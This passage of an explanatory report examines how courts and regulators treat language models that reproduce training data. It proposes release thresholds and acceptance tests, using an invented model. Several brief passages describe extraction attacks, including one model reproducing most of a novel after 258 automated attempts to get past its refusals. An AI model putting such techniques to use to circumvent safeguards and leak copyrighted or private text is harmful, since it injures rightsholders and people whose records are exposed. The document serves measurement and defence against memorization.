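No fixed number of consecutive matching words can settle whether readers still need the original. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, notes that paraphrasing doesn't automatically make an answer lawful. Like Company's example was Gemini's summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The summary included a pool, with exact dimensions, that the article never mentioned. Szpunar thought the summary probably didn't infringe.

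For the separate right to make an article available to the public, Szpunar asks whether the article's expression is "systematically" recognizable in answers to questions about it. This is the closest any of these authorities comes to a rate. The natural denominator would be questions about one article, so the rate can't be calculated from 24 copies in 20 million conversations on all subjects.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. Szpunar suggests that the exception for text and data mining generally allows training. He warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional, so they don't settle the dispute over memorization.

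### American fair use

The American doctrine of fair use allows people to copy protected works without permission in some circumstances. In June 2025, two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use, and both considered what the models could output.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed, as the authors who sued had claimed, that Anthropic's models had memorized their books. But the authors did not allege that any infringing copies had reached users, and Anthropic used filters to prevent this. Alsup wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. For a hosted product, this reasoning favours testing the output with the filters on, whereas the Munich judges would also look at the weights.

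In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria cited an expert who had tried to force Meta's Llama models to reproduce the plaintiffs' books and got no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any book. Chhabria did not make that figure a general limit. Lemley and Cooper note that he also stressed how little evidence the plaintiffs had offered of harm to the market for their books.

A different test could have changed that finding. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. According to PPC Land, the court also cited effective output filters, but these offer little protection once a developer publishes the model's weights, as Meta does with Llama.

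In a third case, a federal appeals court ruled the other way on September 29, 2026, finding that ROSS Intelligence's use of Westlaw's case summaries for its legal search tool was not fair use. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026), so the ruling doesn't settle the fair use question for chatbots.

In 2025, a court in New York declined to dismiss claims that OpenAI's models produced outputs too similar to the plaintiffs' works. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI's fair-use defence in September 2026. The combined cases were still pending in November, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (November 2026).

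OpenAI has compared its case in the New York court to Google Books, a searchable collection of scanned books that an appeals court found to be fair use even though the plaintiffs had recovered 16 percent of a book's text. OpenAI contrasts this with the average of less than 4.4 percent that the publishers' experts extracted from each work. The comparison is weak because an average that low could include some articles that the experts recovered almost completely. The 16 percent figure also came from a single case, in which the text was recovered in scattered snippets, and the judges did not make it a legal limit.

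### When a model might count as a copy

According to Lemley and Cooper, no American court has decided whether a model itself contains copies of the works it has memorized. Judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is an unlawful adaptation of everything it trained on, but that claim doesn't depend on memorization. This open question matters most to developers who publish weights, because anyone who distributes weights containing a copy of a novel also distributes the novel.

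Copyright law has never had to address whether information that might or might not produce a work is a copy of it, and Lemley and Cooper find little help in the statute or past cases. They therefore expect judges to take a functional approach and rule that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented AI developers in several copyright cases, although he had no clients as of July 2026.

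Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short snippet, so it would probably contain a copy. The passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that would take longer than the age of the universe to extract would not count as copies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is harder to classify because it reproduced most of *Harry Potter* only after 258 attempts to get past its refusals. A judge could call that straightforward because software made the attempts automatically, or difficult because no ordinary reader would make them. Any such judgment depends on how many queries are allowed, as does the distinction between memorized and extractable text.

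Lemley and Cooper think this outcome is the most likely one under current law, but they call it unsatisfying as policy and suggest changing the law. One problem is that a model's legal status could change without any change to its weights if someone finds a better attack after release, as happened with ChatGPT. The alternatives also have problems. A model could contain illegal copies that nobody could ever read if all memorized text counted. If only outputs counted, a company could distribute weights from which anyone could easily extract a novel, and the weights would not be a copy.

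### The measurement each rule calls for

Most of these rules call for results about individual people or works, which an overall regurgitation rate doesn't provide. The measurements below are inferred from the rules because none of the authorities prescribes a complete procedure.

| Rule | What it examines | Standard | Most relevant measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPB opinion | Weights and outputs | Insignificant likelihood for every person | Highest chance of extracting any one person's data by realistic means, with and without access to the weights |
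| CNIL guidance | Outputs | Developers query their own models | Personal data returned for a chosen list of requests |
| Code of practice | Outputs | Appropriate safeguards | Copying with the safeguards on, compared with the same test with them off |
| Munich rulings | Weights and outputs | Memorization of a particular work | Extraction of each work with simple prompts, checked against matched controls |
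| London ruling, under English law as it stands | Weights | Whether the model has ever contained a copy | Extraction of the claimant's own works from the weights |
| Szpunar's opinion | Outputs | Recognizable expression that replaces the original | Share of answers about one article that reuse its expression, as judged by readers |
| American fair-use rulings | Mainly outputs | No fixed amount; market harm also matters | Longest passage and share of each work that users can obtain, with filters as they are in the released product |
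| Lemley and Cooper's prediction | Weights, tested through outputs | Straightforward to extract | Attempts, cost and amount of original text needed to extract each work |

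## What threshold could justify withholding a model

Since no law or court has set a maximum rate, a developer who wants a release gate has to choose one and defend it. Measurements don't supply the limit. Barmina and colleagues note that judging the risk to a particular document or rightsholder takes a threshold from outside the test. The case for withholding a model because it copies too much rests on four premises:

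1. The developer can measure the rate well enough to tell which side of the limit it is on.
2. The rate predicts harm.
3. Withholding the model prevents harm that a filter or a later fix would not.
4. That harm outweighs the cost of the delay.

If any of them fails, the developer should release the model or find a cheaper remedy.

### Whether developers can measure the rate

Sceptics can point to the New York litigation. According to OpenAI (2025), the publishers first proposed a sample of over 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, then asked for 120 million and eventually accepted 20 million. The publishers now say deletions and substitutions skewed even that sample. If the parties still can't agree on ChatGPT's reproduction rate years after its launch, a developer can hardly know the rate for a model that nobody has used.

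A release decision requires less precision than a lawsuit. With a limit of 10 copies per million conversations, ChatGPT would pass easily, whether its rate for news articles is 1.2 per million, as OpenAI's expert found, or 1.1, as the experts for the *Times* and the *Daily News* group found. The sample contained 24 copies, and it would have taken 200 to reach the limit. At 1.2 per million, a sample of 1.4 billion conversations would have contained about 1,700 copies and cut the relative standard error from 20 to 2.4 percent, but the added precision would matter only for a model close to the limit.

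A sample of conversations can't show that a model protects everyone whose private records are in its training data. The developer can instead test the records directly. A single pass through the model gives the probability that it completes a known phone number after a given prompt, so testing a million numbers is feasible. Invented numbers in the same format can serve as controls. The result still covers only the prompts that the developer tried.

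### Whether copies cause harm

OpenAI has some evidence against the second premise. Its expert, the economist Avi Goldfarb, studied whether people visited the publishers' websites less after they started using ChatGPT, and found no effect. OpenAI adds that the *Times* has increased its revenue since ChatGPT's release and passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025. It says the publishers' experts criticized Goldfarb's study without measuring the effect themselves.

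The study is about ChatGPT as a whole, though, and copies are so rare that they could hardly affect a newspaper's traffic even if each one replaced a visit. It therefore suggests that copying at this rate does publishers little commercial harm, but it can't show that a much higher rate would be harmless. It also doesn't address private data, because a chatbot can reveal a patient's diagnosis without reducing traffic to the hospital's website.

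A more serious problem is that a single rate counts a copied software licence and a copied patient diagnosis equally. A model's rate could halve because it reproduces fewer licences, even if it reproduces more diagnoses. The second premise is plausible only if the developer counts different kinds of text separately.

### What withholding adds to a filter

For a hosted product, the third premise is the weakest. The developer can add a passage to its output filter within hours of discovering that the model reproduces it, and people can keep using the model.

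A filter can't help anyone whose text the model has already reproduced. If the developer searches a random 1 percent of replies, the model will produce a given passage 100 times on average before the search finds it. Searching every reply would be better. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI keeps recent logs in searchable form for 30 days, but OpenAI told the court in 2025 that it would need to build a custom system to search a large set of logs for particular content.

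Searching logs also raises privacy concerns, which OpenAI cited when it objected to handing over all 20 million conversations. It proposed instead that software search the logs for matching word sequences and that the parties see only the relevant conversations. A developer could monitor its own product in the same way.

The third premise is much stronger for private data than for most copyrighted text. A hundred disclosures of someone's diagnosis are much worse than a hundred copies of a software licence, and the developer can't undo them. The licence copies do little damage, so a filter is enough for them.

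### Weighing the delay

According to OpenAI (2026), people use its models for education, healthcare and scientific research, among other purposes. Delaying such a model to prevent a few hundred copied paragraphs seems disproportionate.

Most of those people already have an older model, though, so a delay costs them only the improvement, and only for a few weeks or months. The developer can compare this cost with the copies that a repair would prevent:

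break-even harm per copy = cost of delay ÷ (expected conversations × (rate without the repair − rate with it))

Suppose Larkspur, the invented model, would produce 4 copies of training data per million conversations with a filter, and 0.8 if the developer also retrained it. Over 100 million conversations, retraining would prevent 320 copies. If the delay costs $3.2 million, including the loss to users, retraining is worthwhile only if the average copy does more than $10,000 of harm. That much harm is implausible for a copied software licence but quite possible for a copied medical record.

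The "rate without the repair" has to be measured with the filter on. Otherwise the calculation overstates how many copies the delay prevents, because the filter would have stopped some of them anyway. A larger audience doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for waiting, because it increases the benefits lost to delay as well as the number of copies.

Nobody has good estimates of the harm per copy, so the formula can't produce a precise limit. It can still rule out some decisions, such as delaying a chatbot for months because it reproduces licence text. The copying test need not delay a release, because it could run alongside existing safety evaluations. OpenAI says it already puts each model through a series of these before deployment.

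### From a rate to a number of copies

The same rate can sound alarming or reassuring depending on how it is expressed. A rate of 1.2 copies per million conversations means about 1,200 copies in a billion conversations, but only a 1 in 1,700 chance that someone who has 500 conversations a year will receive a copy in that year.

The 20 million ChatGPT logs in the sample were reportedly 0.5 percent of those OpenAI had preserved. If so, OpenAI had preserved 4 billion conversations, which at the sample's rate would contain about 4,800 copies of the publishers' articles.

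The figure of 0.5 percent for the sample's share of all conversations appears to be at least ten times too high. Tobitt (2025), in *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers*, puts the share at less than 0.05 percent. This is consistent with a court order, quoted by OpenAI, that describes a reduction from "tens of billions to 20 million". At exactly 0.05 percent, there would be 40 billion conversations and about 48,000 copies, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 31,000 to 71,000. Since the true share is lower, the total would be higher.

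According to OpenAI, the parties had agreed to use a sample to draw conclusions about all of ChatGPT's past conversations, but the accuracy of this estimate depends on that sample, which is disputed.

### Six thresholds for one model

The table applies six possible limits to Larkspur before and after its developer deduplicates the training data and retrains. The output filter is off in both cases. The first version produced 40 copies in a million trial conversations, 34 of licences and page templates and 6 from a much-quoted novel. The retrained version produced 2 of licences and page templates and 6 from the novel. All the limits and results are invented.

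| Threshold | First version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| No copies in a million conversations | Fails (40) | Fails (8) |
| No worse than the previous model, at 60 per million | Passes (40) | Passes (8) |
| No more than matched unseen text, at 4 in 10,000 passages | Fails (120) | Fails (33) |
| At most 1,000 expected copies in 100 million conversations | Fails (4,000) | Passes (800) |
| At most 5% coverage of any one work | Fails (22%) | Fails (20%) |
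| Separate limits: 50 per million for licences, 10 for books, and no private record in 1,000 attempts | Fails (34, 6, one phone number) | Fails (2, 6, one phone number) |

A developer can meet a limit of zero copies by testing less. A model that copies its training data in an average of 1 in 25,000 conversations has a 67 percent chance of producing no copies in a test of 10,000. The rule therefore needs a minimum sample size, but with a large sample, many models that hardly ever copy will fail.

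Comparing a model with the previous one is easy and catches sudden increases in the reproduction rate. It can miss gradual increases if the developer ignores differences too small to distinguish from chance. Five successive increases of 20 percent would raise the rate to about two and a half times its original level.

Requiring a model to do no better on its training text than on unseen text amounts to banning memorization. Almost any large model would fail, and a bigger test would make failure more likely because it can detect smaller differences. Suitable unseen text may also not exist. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, since there will be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle to use for comparison. They also note that researchers prefer a low false-positive rate because they consider it worse to overstate memorization than to understate it. A developer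 checking for memorized medical records should probably take the opposite view and accept more false positives.

A cap on expected copies more directly limits how much copying will happen, which is what matters. But whether a model passes depends on the size of its audience. With 10 million conversations, the first version would produce 400 copies and pass, so the developer would have to repeat the calculation as the product grew. The retrained version also passes, although it copies the novel about as much as before.

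Only the coverage limit is sure to flag the novel. Applying it requires a list of works to test, a stated probability and a fixed prompt length. A percentage alone is a poor limit for long works, since 5 percent of a 90,000-word novel is 4,500 words, or about a chapter. A second limit on the length of the longest reproduced passage would help.

Separate limits by severity best fit the second premise, because the developer can tolerate licence text without tolerating leaked phone numbers. They also take the most work, since people have to agree on the categories and sort the copies into them. A reasonable gate would combine these limits with a coverage cap. The comparison with the previous model is a useful warning but shouldn't be enough to approve a release.

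### A guarantee in place of a measurement

Another approach is to build the model so that it can't depend too heavily on any one work. Vyas and colleagues proposed a version of this, near access-freeness, in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). It compares the released model with a "safe" model that had no access to a given work, because in many countries a copyright claim requires proof that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar.

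In the strictest version of the definition, a model is k-near access-free on a prompt if, for every protected work and every possible output,

P(output | prompt, released model) ≤ 2^k × P(output | prompt, model trained without the work)

The parameter k limits how much more likely any output can be when the work is in the training data than when it isn't. If k is 0, including the work can't make any output more likely. Each increase of 1 in k doubles the permitted ratio between the two probabilities.

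One way to build such a model is to split the training data into two halves, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each. The combined model gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities, scaled up to total 1. Suppose one model memorized a passage and gives it a probability of 0.9, while the other was not trained on it and gives it 10^-20. If the lower probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 0.1, the combined model produces the passage with a probability of 10^-20 ÷ 0.1, or 10^-19. Scaling multiplies each of the lower probabilities by 10, so no output is more than 10 times as likely as under either model, and k is about 3.3.

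If documents in both halves of the training data quote the same sentence, the protection fails for that sentence, so the developer still has to find duplicates. The developer also has to train two models, one on each half.

Under this definition, someone still has to decide what value of k is acceptable, as Vyas and colleagues acknowledge. The right value depends on the text. A k of 20 allows an output to be about a million times more likely than it is under the safe model. A 50-token passage with a probability of 10^-26 under the safe model would still be extremely unlikely to appear, at 10^-20. But a ten-digit phone number that the safe model would produce once in 10 billion attempts could appear once in 10,000.

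*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can meet the definition and still enable verbatim copying. The guarantee covers a single prompt written independently of the training data, but not a series of prompts, or even one prompt based on a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

A model can stay within the limit on each prompt and still reproduce a long passage over a series of prompts. Suppose k is 1 and a user asks for a text one word at a time. If the safe model would give the correct next word half the time, the limit allows the released model to give it every time. After 50 prompts the user could have 50 correct words, although the safe model had only about one chance in a quadrillion of producing them all. Someone trying to extract a book would use many prompts, so a developer who trained a model this way would still need to run extraction tests.

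### A worked acceptance test

Larkspur's developer plans to offer it as a chat product and wants a release test for ordinary copying. It would release a model that makes 2 copies per million conversations, but not one that makes 10. It will run a million conversations, each based on a different user's prompt, and count passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The model passes if it makes 4 copies or fewer.

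If λ is the number of copies expected in the sample, the chance of passing is

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24)

The five terms in brackets correspond to finding 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 copies.

| True rate per million | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 94.7% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 17% |
| 10 | 2.9% |

The test passes a bad model 2.9 percent of the time and fails a good one 5.3 percent of the time. If a model's reproduction rate falls between the rates that define good and bad, the result depends largely on luck. The developer should choose those two rates so that it could accept either decision for a model between them, or run a larger test.

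These chances assume that the search finds every copy. If it misses one in five, a model with 10 copies per million has a 10 percent chance of passing. Increasing the sample to 1.25 million conversations restores the original chances.

Larkspur's first version, with 40 copies, clearly fails. The developer could have stopped the test at the fifth copy, which would come after about 125,000 conversations on average. It has four options, from the least to the most costly:

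1. **Filter.** Only 4 of the 40 copies came from passages that appeared once, so the Good–Turing estimate is that about 10 percent of future copies will come from new passages. Adding the known passages to the filter should therefore reduce the rate to about 4 per million. At that rate, Larkspur has a 63 percent chance of passing.
2. **Retrain.** Deduplication reduces the unfiltered rate to 8 per million. If a filter again stops 90 percent of copies, the rate falls to 0.8 and Larkspur will almost certainly pass.
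3. **Restrict access.** A version that passes only with the filter on can go into the chat product, but the developer shouldn't publish its weights. It should also test the API separately. OpenAI says that the prompts with which the authors' expert extracted book text through its API, in 0.53 percent of attempts, do not work in ChatGPT.
4. **Withhold.** This is the right choice if none of the other options brings the rate down far enough, or if the remaining copies are too harmful to risk.

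The developer has to test each repaired version again with new prompts. Only a few attempts should be allowed, since a bad model has an 8.5 percent chance of passing at least one of three tests.

Larkspur also failed the separate test for private records because it revealed a woman's phone number. One number doesn't justify withholding a hosted product, since the developer can block it in several formats and have the model refuse requests for it. If a model revealed five thousand patients' diagnoses, the developer should withhold it until retraining removes the records, because it could describe a diagnosis in many ways that no filter would recognize.

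### Why published weights need a stricter rule

Publishing the weights makes the third premise much stronger, because the developer can't add a filter afterwards or withdraw the model. The developer also can't estimate how many copies of training data the model will produce, since it doesn't know how many conversations people will have with the model on their own computers.

Releasing the weights also increases the number of attempts a user can make. Suppose Larkspur outputs a private record once in a million attempts. A hosted product that cuts a user off after 1,000 attempts gives that user a 0.1 percent chance of obtaining the record. Someone running the weights at 1,000 attempts per second has a 95 percent chance of obtaining it within 50 minutes. In a year, the same person could probably extract any record whose probability of appearing is above 10^-10 per attempt.

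The chance of guessing a random ten-digit number at the first attempt is one in ten billion. When a model's weights are published, the limit for reproducing phone numbers from the training data should therefore be close to the rate at which the model produces comparable numbers it was not trained on. That limit is too strict for a hosted chatbot that sometimes quotes a novel.

Tests on books don't need so many attempts, because nobody would spend a year extracting a page from a $10 novel. The 100,000 attempts per passage that Cooper and colleagues used as an illustration are already generous.

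Larkspur's developer might therefore set two rules, with the numbers again only illustrative:

| | Hosted product | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | Chat product with its filter on | Base, chat and fine-tuned models without a filter |
| Ordinary copying | At most 4 copies in a million conversations | The same limit without a filter |
| Private records | None extractable in 1,000 attempts | None more likely than matched invented records |
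| Coverage of one work | At most 5% with the filter on | At most 1% within 100,000 attempts per passage |
| If the model fails | Filter first, then retrain | Retrain, or don't publish the weights |

If a stricter rule led developers to stop publishing weights, outsiders would find it harder to check the developers' measurements of memorization. Most of the detailed studies of memorization used models with public weights, because outsiders can't calculate exact probabilities for most commercial products. Developers could reduce this problem by giving independent researchers supervised access to the unpublished weights.

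Under these rules, the developer can offer the retrained Larkspur as a chat product once the filter covers the novel and the phone number. It should withhold the weights, because the model still contains both.
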